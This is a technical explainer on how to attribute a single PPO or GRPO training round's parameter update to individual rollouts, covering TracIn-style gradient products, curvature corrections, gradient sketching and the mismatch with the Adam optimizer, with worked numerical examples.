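# Attributing a single PPO or GRPO update to the rollouts behind it

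## Background: training rounds and data attribution

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a numerical reward grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Data attribution is the study of which training data produced a given behaviour in a trained model. Researchers designed most of its methods for datasets that are complete before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its data during training, so changing one early piece of data would change much of the data that follows.

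Local attribution measures how much each item of data contributed to the change in the parameters during one training cycle, while the batch of data is fixed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a close relative of PPO designed for language models.

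### Training rounds

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every action a model could take in a given state. In a control task, the state might be the joint angles of a simulated robot, and the action might be a motor torque. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ means the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$.

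A rollout is one episode of the task, or one model response, generated by the current policy. PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, meaning they learn from fresh rollouts and then discard them. In each training round, the policy generates a batch of rollouts, called the rollout buffer, and the optimizer takes one or more gradient steps on that buffer. The updated policy then generates a new buffer for the next round.

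Rounds vary a good deal in size. In their control experiments, Hu and colleagues collected 2,048 state-action steps per round and made ten passes over them in minibatches of 64, taking 320 gradient steps before collecting new data. A run on FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, lasted 50 rounds. When they trained a language model to write less toxic text, they collected 256 responses per round and made four passes over them, and the run lasted 109 rounds.

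### The policy gradient and PPO

The goal is a policy that earns a high return, the total reward over an episode. Raw returns are a poor teaching signal for single actions, because a mediocre action in a lucky episode looks good. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average in the same state. PPO usually obtains it with the help of a second network, the value function $V(s)$, trained to predict the return from state $s$. The building block is the surprise at each step,

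$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ adds up the surprises from step $t$ onward, with weights that shrink for later steps. If $V$ is wrong, the advantage can be wrong too, even in sign.

With advantages in hand, the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

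$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The sum already has the form that attribution needs, with one term per record. (A record is the unit that will receive a score: a state-action step in control tasks, usually a whole response in language models.)

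The difficulty is that this estimate holds for the policy that generated the data. After a few steps on the same buffer the policy has moved, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated steps on the plain objective often produce destructively large updates. Their remedy starts from the probability ratio

$$\rho_i(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

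in which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the start of the round. The ratio begins at 1 and drifts as training proceeds. PPO maximizes the clipped objective

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\Big(\rho_i \hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big),$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a record with advantage $+2$ whose action has become 1.3 times as likely as before. The unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped one is 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. It stays there if the probability rises further, and the record stops contributing to the gradient. With advantage $-2$ and the same ratio, the minimum is the unclipped $-2.6$, and the gradient still works to bring the probability down. Clipping thus removes the incentive to overshoot but leaves the incentive to correct a mistake.

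Clipping had a large effect on training. Schulman and colleagues compared variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged $-0.39$, worse than the random policy.

### GRPO

For a language model the value function is awkward. It is typically another network of about the same size as the policy, and it has to predict a return at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the group's average takes the place of the value estimate. The advantage of response $i$ is

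$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token in the response receives the same value.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and only one answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. If all four had been right, every reward would equal the mean, so every numerator would be zero and the group would not move the policy. Each response's reward therefore affects the advantages of the other responses in its group, which complicates any method that tries to score responses separately.

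The rest of the objective stays close to PPO:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

Here $J_i$ is the term for response $i$, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that response, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for a single token, $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving. The main experiment in *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and took a single update on each batch. With one step per batch, the ratio is still exactly 1 when the optimizer computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. Hu and colleagues took 320 steps on one buffer, so the ratio could move away from 1 after the first step and clipping could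 take effect. The number of steps also affects how well a score computed at the start of a round describes the whole round.

### Attribution when the dataset stays fixed

Attribution needs something to explain. The target function $f(\theta)$ is a measurable quantity that depends on the parameters, for example the loss on a test example or the log-probability of some behaviour. The most direct way to define a record's importance is the leave-one-out effect: repeat the training without record $z$ and see how the target changes,

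$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters that come out of the repeated training. If the target drops when $z$ is missing, $z$ had been holding it up. An influence score is an estimate of a record's contribution without the retraining, and by the usual convention it carries the opposite sign: positive for a record that pushed the target up.

Retraining once per record is out of the question for a large dataset, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Instead of deleting a training point, they increase its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and work out how the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift. For the loss $L$ on a test example the answer is

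$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

This measures how fast the test loss would change if the training point's weight in the training loss increased slightly and the model moved to its new optimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It accounts for the other training points, whose losses limit parameter movement more in some directions than in others. Deleting one of $n$ points changes its weight by $-1/n$, so multiplying the formula by $-1/n$ estimates the leave-one-out effect.

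The derivation requires that $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss over a fixed set of points, and that this loss be twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum. The estimate is good when these conditions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to recognize handwritten digits, then retrained it after removing each of the 500 most influential training points in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones. A policy in the middle of a PPO run does not meet these conditions, because it has not reached a minimum and its loss changes every round with the buffer.

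Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took another route, which they named TracIn. They follow the training as it happened and credit each example with the change in the target at the steps that used it. A single gradient step with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t$ times the gradient of the training loss $\ell$. To first order, the resulting drop in the loss on a test example $z'$ is the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. With minibatches $B_t$ of size $b$, and angle brackets for the inner product, the sum over training is

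$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, B_t \ni z} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\; \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \big\rangle.$$

It measures how much the steps that used $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$ during the actual training run. The score is positive when the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point the same way, because a step that lowers the loss on $z$ then also lowers it on $z'$. Any differentiable target function can replace the test loss, with the sign adjusted. The formula doesn't require a minimum or a Hessian, so it is a more natural starting point for reinforcement learning. In a small test on a digit classifier, the changes predicted by the first-order approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes per update.

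TracIn and the leave-one-out effect can disagree even on a fixed dataset. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change almost nothing because the other has the same effect, yet TracIn gives credit to both. Deleting an example early in training would alter the parameters at which the optimizer computes every later gradient, and TracIn has no term for that. TracIn divides up a change that occurred, so one has to check case by case whether its scores also predict what would have happened without an example.

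### Why the whole run is harder

The most obvious obstacle to leave-one-out retraining is the time it takes. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that store experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. The buffer grows by one item per training iteration, so leaving out each item in turn and retraining takes the square of the original number of iterations. For a simulated humanoid, the paper estimates that this would take more than 462 days, compared with about one day for its own approximate method. This is also the easier version of the procedure, because the retrained agent learns only from the remaining stored experience and never collects anything new.

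In on-policy training, a rollout can affect a run in two ways, which *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the optimization effect and the sampling effect. The optimization effect is the rollout's influence through parameter updates, with all later data held fixed. The sampling effect, which on-policy training adds, is its influence through the different rollouts that the changed policy later produces. A full leave-one-out effect for a run includes both, and the two interact because different parameters produce different rollouts, which in turn change the parameters in the next round.

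Random sampling makes the second route hard to trace with gradients. A language model draws each token at random from a list of probabilities. A slight change to the parameters usually leaves the sampled token the same, but a somewhat larger one can change it, and the rest of the response may then be completely different. An individual rollout therefore has no useful derivative with respect to the parameters. The average over all possible rollouts does have a derivative, obtained with the same log-probability method as the policy gradient, and later cross-round estimators use it. But an average over possible futures differs from the one future that the run recorded, and a single rerun without the record would differ from the original partly by chance.

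*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) formally distinguishes the two counterfactuals. In replay, the altered learner trains on the data that the original run collected. In what Rege calls conditional intervention, the history stays fixed up to and including the record being attributed, and the altered learner then collects its own data. The two are equivalent when the dataset is fixed. Rege proved that in reinforcement learning they can have opposite signs, even in a two-round bandit (a task with no states, only a choice between options of unknown payoff).

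Rege's update rule keeps the arithmetic short. A learner pulls arm 1 with probability $p$ and arm 0 otherwise, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. When arm 1 gives a reward of 1, the learner adds $\eta/p$ to the log-odds of choosing arm 1. When arm 0 gives a reward of 1, the learner subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$ from those log-odds. A reward of 0 changes nothing. Suppose the learner pulled arm 1 in round 1 and got a reward of 1, and the target is the log-odds of arm 1 after round 2. Giving round 1 a little more weight raises the log-odds at the start of round 2. How much of that rise remains after round 2?

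If the learner really pulls again, all of it. Let the arms pay with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The average step in round 2 is $p\,\mu_1\,\eta/p - (1-p)\,\mu_0\,\eta/(1-p) = \eta(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which does not depend on $p$, so a unit of extra log-odds at the start is a unit at the end. Replay gives a different answer. With the second pull frozen, a higher $p$ makes the step $\eta/p$ smaller and the opposing step $\eta/(1-p)$ larger, and nothing makes up for it by having arm 1 come up more often. Averaged over the pulls that might have been frozen, the surviving share is

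$$1 - \eta\big(\mu_1(1-p) + \mu_0\, p\big).$$

With $p = 0.5$, $\mu_1 = 0.9$, $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and a very large learning rate of $\eta = 2$, this comes to $-0.4$. Replay would mark the round-1 record as harmful to arm 1, although it actually helped.

At $\eta = 0.1$ the share is 0.93, close to the true value of 1. This agrees with another of Rege's results, that the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is small and the policy stays away from certainty in either direction. So the sampling effect need not be large in every run. But Rege's proof is for a simple bandit, and it may not apply to a PPO run with a neural network and hundreds of steps per round.

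More detailed replay does not generally recover a record's effect once the learner collects new data. Rege constructed environments that match on the outcome of every possible replay but differ in this effect. The frozen log contains no information about how changing the learner would change the data that follows. The effect can be recovered from logged data if the learner influences the future only through its own known action probabilities and the logged actions cover those the altered learner would take. One can then reweight each logged future by how much more or less likely it would have been under the altered policy.

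### One round at a time

Hu and colleagues avoid the circular dependency between data and model by analyzing one training round at a time. In round $k$, the buffer is complete before the first gradient step and stays fixed during the updates. They explain only the change from the parameters $\theta^{(k)}$ at the start of the round to $\theta^{(k+1)}$ at the end, using an adaptation of TracIn to score each record in the buffer. The sampling effect is zero over this interval because no sampling occurs between the use of a record and the measurement of the target.

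Hu and colleagues presented the work as an oral at NeurIPS 2025. In their slides they called it "the first data attribution framework for online RL", where online means that the model keeps collecting data while it learns. They used it to ask which experience is most helpful or harmful "for the agent's current stage of training". A year earlier, however, Hiraoka and colleagues had estimated the influence of single experiences for agents that also collect data as they learn. Those agents draw on a long-lived replay buffer, and the method requires a special form of training in which each experience switches off its own random subset of the network. The claim to be first looks sound if limited to on-policy algorithms such as PPO. *RL-IF* also credits Hu and colleagues with bringing attribution to online reinforcement learning, but this is weak corroboration because four of its six authors worked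 on the paper it credits.

Hu and colleagues left GRPO to future work. They conceded that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, which they attributed partly to TracIn and mainly to the difficulty of tracing causes through data that depend on the model. The second problem does not arise within a single round. To measure a record's leave-one-out effect for the round, one can return to $\theta^{(k)}$, remove the record from the buffer, rerun the same gradient steps and compare the results. This requires repeating the round's optimization once for each record.

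## Deriving and computing the scores for one round

Rerunning a round from the same starting parameters and on the same buffer, but without record $z$, shows exactly how much that record contributed. Gradients can approximate this contribution with a small fraction of the computation.

### The question in symbols

Let the round take $M$ gradient steps, from $\theta_0 = \theta^{(k)}$ to $\theta_M = \theta^{(k+1)}$. Write $g_i(\theta)$ for the gradient of record $i$'s term in the clipped objective, $B_j$ for the minibatch at step $j$, and $b$ for the size of that minibatch. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step is

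$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} + \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in B_j} g_i(\theta_{j-1}).$$

The sign is positive because PPO maximizes its objective. The altered round starts from the same $\theta_0$ and leaves $z$ out of every sum:

$$\theta_j^{-z} = \theta_{j-1}^{-z} + \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in B_j,\; i \neq z} g_i(\theta_{j-1}^{-z}).$$

The record's contribution to the round is then

$$C(z) = f(\theta_M) - f(\theta_M^{-z}),$$

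which is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.

Nothing else about the round changes. The other records stay in the same minibatches, in the same order, and each keeps its advantage and its old log-probability. Keeping the advantages fixed is a choice. In a control task, a step's advantage sums the temporal-difference errors at later steps of the episode, so recomputing it after a deletion would change the advantages of earlier steps. The problem is stronger in GRPO, because each response's advantage depends on its whole group. The divisor $b$ also stays the same, and the worked example below shows why that matters.

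The scores derived below take as given two things that deleting a record could change in ordinary PPO code, which are how much the optimizer shrinks large gradients and how many steps it takes. In their control experiments, Hu and colleagues capped the norm of each minibatch gradient at 0.5. When the cap applies, deleting one record changes how much the gradients of the others shrink. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score whole responses while training language models with PPO. They stop a round early if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the buffer, so deleting a record could change the number of steps.

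The papers also use different sign conventions. Hu and colleagues differentiate an objective that PPO maximizes, so a positive score marks a record that supports the target. Liu and colleagues measure how deleting a record affects the negative of a return-like target. The deletion and the negative target each reverse the sign, so the reversals cancel and a negative score still marks a harmful record. Shu and colleagues multiply the gradients of two losses, and the product is positive when a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the loss on their validation examples. In the derivations here, $g_z$ is the gradient of the objective, a positive score means that the record pushed the target up, and the predicted effect of deleting the record has the opposite sign. Code that minimizes a loss needs one extra minus sign.

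### The gradient product

TracIn's first-order approximation carries over directly to the steps of a round:

$$f(\theta_j) - f(\theta_{j-1}) \approx \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in B_j} \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_{j-1}),\, g_i(\theta_{j-1}) \big\rangle.$$

Each term on the right belongs to one record. Adding up the terms for record $z$ over all the steps that used it gives its influence score,

$$I(z) = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{j:\, z \in B_j} \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_{j-1}),\, g_z(\theta_{j-1}) \big\rangle.$$

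Hu and colleagues make ten passes over the buffer in their control experiments, so the sum has ten terms per record. They leave out the factor $\eta/b$, which doesn't affect the signs or the ranking as long as it is constant during the round. With the factor included, all the records' scores add up to the total change in the target, apart from first-order approximation error.

The same score follows from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the possible subgroups. Applying the rule to a whole training run would require retraining on a vast number of subsets of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead applies it to one gradient step at a time, with the change in a validation loss as the payoff. To first order, a record adds the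 same amount whichever other records are in the batch, so its Shapley value for the step is its gradient product.

Wang and colleagues also checked the approximation while training GPT-2. For a single step, the first-order estimate of the change in loss was generally within 10% of the true change. A second-order version, which uses the curvature of the validation loss, came within 4%. It also accounts for how each record interacts with the rest of the batch, so a record with many near-copies in the batch gets a lower value.

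### A worked example

This example uses a policy with two actions and a single parameter $x$, where the probability of action 1 is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 0$ both actions have probability 0.5. The target is the log-probability of action 1, whose gradient there is 0.5. The log-probability of action 0 has gradient $-0.5$. The buffer holds four records, and the optimizer averages their gradients and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.4. Each record's gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its own action's log-probability.

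| Action | Advantage | Gradient $g_i$ | Product with target gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $+1$ | $+0.5$ | $+0.25$ |
| 1 | $-0.5$ | $-0.25$ | $-0.125$ |
| 0 | $-1$ | $+0.5$ | $+0.25$ |
| 0 | $+0.8$ | $-0.4$ | $-0.20$ |

The record with action 0 and advantage $-1$ supports action 1 as strongly as the record in which the policy took action 1 and did well, because training on it makes action 0, the only alternative, less likely.

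The products add up to 0.175. Multiplying by $\eta/b = 0.1$ gives a predicted rise of 0.0175 in the target. The step actually moves $x$ to 0.035, and the log-probability rises by 0.0173. Without the last record, whose product is $-0.20$, the target should end 0.020 higher than it did with the record included. A rerun gives an increase of 0.0195.

That rerun still divides by four, which gives a gain of 0.0195. If the code instead averages over the three remaining records, each counts for more, and the gain is 0.031. Both figures are correct, but the second includes the effect of that extra weight, and only the fixed divisor matches the score.

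The difference can even change the sign of the answer. When the divisor shrinks to $b-1$, the first-order effect of deleting $z$ becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{b-1}\big(\bar p - p_z\big),$$

where $p_z$ is the record's product and $\bar p$ is the average product in the batch. For the last record this gives $\frac{0.4}{3}(0.04375 + 0.20) = 0.0325$, close to the 0.031 from the rerun. The dividing line between helpful and harmful is now the batch average rather than zero. A record with a small positive product, below the average, did push the target up, yet deleting it and averaging over the rest would push the target up further. Anyone who deletes records on the strength of their scores needs to know which divisor the optimizer uses afterwards.

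### What the product omits

The gradient product, like TracIn in general, has no term for how a record's contribution to a parameter update changes later gradients. Liu and colleagues derive a correction for this as part of a method that tracks influence across many rounds. The correction has a simple form within a single round.

Reduce the weight of $z$ at step $l$ by a small amount and differentiate. Immediately after that step, the parameters have shifted at the rate $\Delta_l = -\frac{\eta}{b}\, g_z(\theta_{l-1})$. At each later step the existing shift carries over, and it also changes the gradient of the minibatch:

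$$\Delta_j = (I - \eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ is the Hessian of the average loss on minibatch $B_j$, with the loss being the negative of the PPO objective. Following the shift to the end of the round, taking the inner product with the target's gradient there, and reversing the sign gives

$$E(z) = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{l:\, z \in B_l} \Big\langle \nabla f(\theta_M),\; (I - \eta H_M)\cdots(I - \eta H_{l+1})\; g_z(\theta_{l-1}) \Big\rangle.$$

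This is the exact derivative of the final target value with respect to the record's weight in the round. The simple product replaces all the matrices with the identity and takes the target's gradient at each step instead of at the end.

Over a long round the matrices can matter a great deal. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each later step shrinks a shift in that direction by 1%, and only about 4% of a shift from the first step is left after the remaining 319 steps of a 320-step round. If the product is 0.001, about 73% is left. Where the curvature is negative, the shift grows instead. So using a record early in the round can have a very different lasting effect from using it near the end, even if the two gradient products are equal. Repeated passes over the buffer reduce the resulting unfairness between records, because each record appears once in every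 pass, but they don't remove the error from the total.

Liu and colleagues work backward through the round because following a separate shift for every record would be slow. They start with the target's gradient at the end of the round and multiply it by $(I - \eta H_j)$ at each step on the way back. At each minibatch, the inner product of the resulting vector with a record's gradient gives that record's score. One backward sweep therefore covers all the records, and automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by the Hessian without forming the matrix. The procedure still needs the parameters from every step of the round. In their language-model experiment, they simplified it further by approximating the Hessian with products of the records' own gradients.

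Clipping remains a problem for any method based on derivatives. PPO's objective has a kink where the probability ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$. Deleting one record may keep another record's ratio from crossing the kink, so that the other record keeps contributing to the gradient. A derivative may not capture this effect, because it describes only an infinitesimal change in the deleted record's weight. Liu and colleagues therefore used a variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving the policy away from the one that generated the data.

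### Scoring at the starting parameters

Both $I(z)$ and $E(z)$ require gradients from every step, so they become available only after the round's updates are over. That is too late for someone who wants to drop harmful records before updating. For filtering, Hu and colleagues therefore compute a single product at the parameters that generated the buffer:

$$I_0(z) = \big\langle \nabla f(\theta^{(k)}),\; g_z(\theta^{(k)}) \big\rangle.$$

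This avoids a full extra pass over the round. Shu and colleagues do much the same, scoring each response once at the current parameters before making two passes of updates.

At the starting parameters the probability ratio is exactly 1 for every record, so clipping has no effect and the gradient of $\rho_z \hat A_z$ is $\hat A_z \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_z \mid s_z)$, the ordinary policy-gradient term. This can change if the optimizer keeps taking full-batch steps on the same buffer. In the four-record example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the probability of action 1 has passed 0.6 after twelve steps, so the ratio for action 1 is above 1.2 and the ratio for action 0 is below 0.8. Clipping then sets the gradients of both records with positive scores to zero. The two records with negative scores keep their gradients, so the thirteenth step makes action 1 less likely. The starting scores don't indicate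 this reversal. They also somewhat overestimate the change over the first twelve steps, since twelve times the first predicted change is 0.21 and the target has risen by 0.186.

Computing the scores only at the starting policy loses no accuracy if the optimizer takes one step per buffer, as in the main GRPO experiment of *DeepSeekMath*, because the optimizer then computes no gradient anywhere else. In a PPO round with hundreds of steps, the scores describe the first step well but become less accurate as the policy moves.

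### Computing the products without storing gradients

Even a single product per record is awkward for a large model. One gradient for the 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Hu and colleagues trained takes about 11 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing one for each of the 256 responses in a buffer would take about 2.8 terabytes. Computing the gradients one at a time avoids the storage but loses the speed that graphics processors gain from working on many examples at once.

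Wang and colleagues' solution is the "ghost dot product", which obtains the inner product of two gradients without forming either one. It relies on the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, produces a vector $\delta$ with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the outer product $a\delta^\top$, a matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of $a$ and an entry of $\delta$. For two records,

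$$\big\langle a\delta^\top,\; a'\delta'^\top \big\rangle = (a \cdot a')\,(\delta \cdot \delta').$$

With $a = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, the first gradient is a matrix with rows $(3, -1)$ and $(6, -2)$. With $a' = (0, 1)$ and $\delta' = (2, 2)$, the second has rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives $12 - 4 = 8$. The shortcut multiplies the dot products $a \cdot a' = 2$ and $\delta \cdot \delta' = 4$, which also gives $8$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut needs about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

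The vectors $a$ and $\delta$ already exist during backpropagation. Wang and colleagues add the loss of the target example to the loss of the batch, run one backward pass, and compute the products layer by layer. They reuse the same quantities for the parameter update, so training needs no second pass. In their GPT-2 experiment, training with first-order scores took nearly the same time as ordinary training, and training with second-order scores took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation.

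With text, a layer processes every token of a response, so the response's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. The inner product of two such gradients has a term for every pair of tokens, one from each response, so the computation grows with the product of the two lengths. This wasn't a problem in Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where the responses were 30 tokens long, but it could be for chains of reasoning thousands of tokens long.

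The ghost dot product also requires the target at the time of the backward pass. Gradient sketching, which compresses each gradient into a short vector, lets one choose the target later. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes multiplying a gradient with $p$ entries by a random matrix $\Phi$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is far smaller than $p$. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the inner products of the short vectors approximate those of the full gradients. One stores the sketch $\Phi g_z$ once per record and reuses it for every target. With $k = 4{,}096$, sketches for the 256 responses above would take up about 4 megabytes.

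*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that a guarantee on inner products isn't enough for scores with an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients, such as those of Koh and Liang. The within-round scores contain no inverse, so this objection doesn't apply to them. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) reports a more worrying result from a test of sketching on GRPO gradients. The test compared similarity rankings before and after projection, using gradients for 50 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the projection used the full gradient, only about 13% of the top tenth was correct, little better than chance. Projecting a subset of the gradient's entries worked better, although it used less information. The paper suggests that this is because the projection amplifies numerical noise in the gradients.

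Sketches also have limited resolution. The typical error in a cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for $k = 4{,}096$, so a sketch of that length can't reliably rank gradients whose similarities differ by less. Limited resolution would not explain why using fewer entries helped. Both problems are easy to detect by comparing exact and sketched products for a few dozen records.

### The mismatch with Adam

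The derivations so far assume SGD. Most language models train with Adam or its close variant AdamW, which process the gradient before using it. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each parameter:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} + \eta\, \frac{\hat m_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}}.$$

The hats mark a correction for the first few steps of training, and the formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

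Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is $(1, 1)$ and a record's gradient is $(-1, 0.2)$. Their dot product is $-0.8$, so the record looks harmful. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, Adam rescales the record's gradient to $(-0.1, 2)$, and the dot product becomes $+1.9$.

The running average $m$ causes a different problem because it can carry gradients from one round into the next. With the usual setting, each step gives the new gradient a weight of 0.1 and the old average a weight of 0.9. The step that uses a record therefore applies only a tenth of its gradient, and later steps apply the rest in shrinking portions. Training code normally keeps the averages between rounds, so the first steps of a round still apply gradients from the previous buffer, and the last records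 of a round continue to move the parameters in the next one. In a round of 320 steps, this affects only the steps near its start and end. With one step per buffer, most of a record's effect on the parameters comes after its own round has ended.

Hu and colleagues avoided the mismatch in five of their six control environments by training with SGD. They used Adam for the sixth environment (a simulated walking robot) and for the language model, with the SGD-based score as an approximation. Shu and colleagues used a plain gradient product with AdamW. Liu and colleagues derived their formula for SGD but ran some experiments with Adam. All three groups reported better training after filtering, so the scores carried useful information, but this doesn't show how closely they matched the effects of individual records.

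Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested predicted effects against measured ones in supervised learning. They deleted one example from one update, replayed the remaining updates, and compared the resulting change in a validation loss with the predicted change. They sorted the possible errors into three kinds: a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, the first-order approximation, and numerical noise, which affects even an exact rerun. The noise was relatively small. The most important mismatch with the training procedure was using an SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW.

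Their remedy, AdamW-influence, differentiates the update the optimizer actually performs. It reduces an example's weight in the gradient and tracks how this changes the parameters and both running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
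|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

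The corrected formula was better in every setting, but it could still be poor at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues trace the remaining error mostly to the first-order approximation, whose error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps between the deletion and the measurement. When only a few steps remained, the corrected scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tested on the digit models.

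This is encouraging for scoring within a round, but with some reservations. These training runs all lasted fewer than 100 steps, whereas a single round in Hu and colleagues' control experiments has 320, so a round is not necessarily short in this sense. Deng and colleagues also found that the optimizer mismatch makes up a larger share of the error when the remaining stretch of training is short, so dividing training into rounds does not make the SGD formula safe to use. They did not test reinforcement learning, which they name as an open question.

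AdamW-influence takes about three times the memory and computation of its SGD counterpart. Ordinary sketching doesn't work with it, because a random projection mixes parameters that Adam scales separately. Deng and colleagues instead compute the scores on several random subsets of the parameters and average the results. They used ten subsets for the language models.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that takes less computation in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They treat Adam's stored averages as fixed at each step and calculate each example's contribution to that step. The resulting scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured contributions. The correlation for SGD-based scores was only 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another, so the harm from the mismatch evidently varies a lot with the setting. Adam's rescaling rules out the ordinary ghost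 dot product, but an approximate version kept training at about 95% of its normal speed. Treating the averages as fixed omits any effect an example has on later steps through those averages. That omission seems acceptable in exchange for correct scaling when the scores already use only the starting parameters.

### What the scores cost

In Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, computing the scores for 256 responses took 2.15 seconds of a 45.28-second round, just under 5%. In the control tasks, scoring 2,048 records took between 0.11 and 0.25 seconds per round, which was 4% to 18% of the time spent on the updates, depending on the task.

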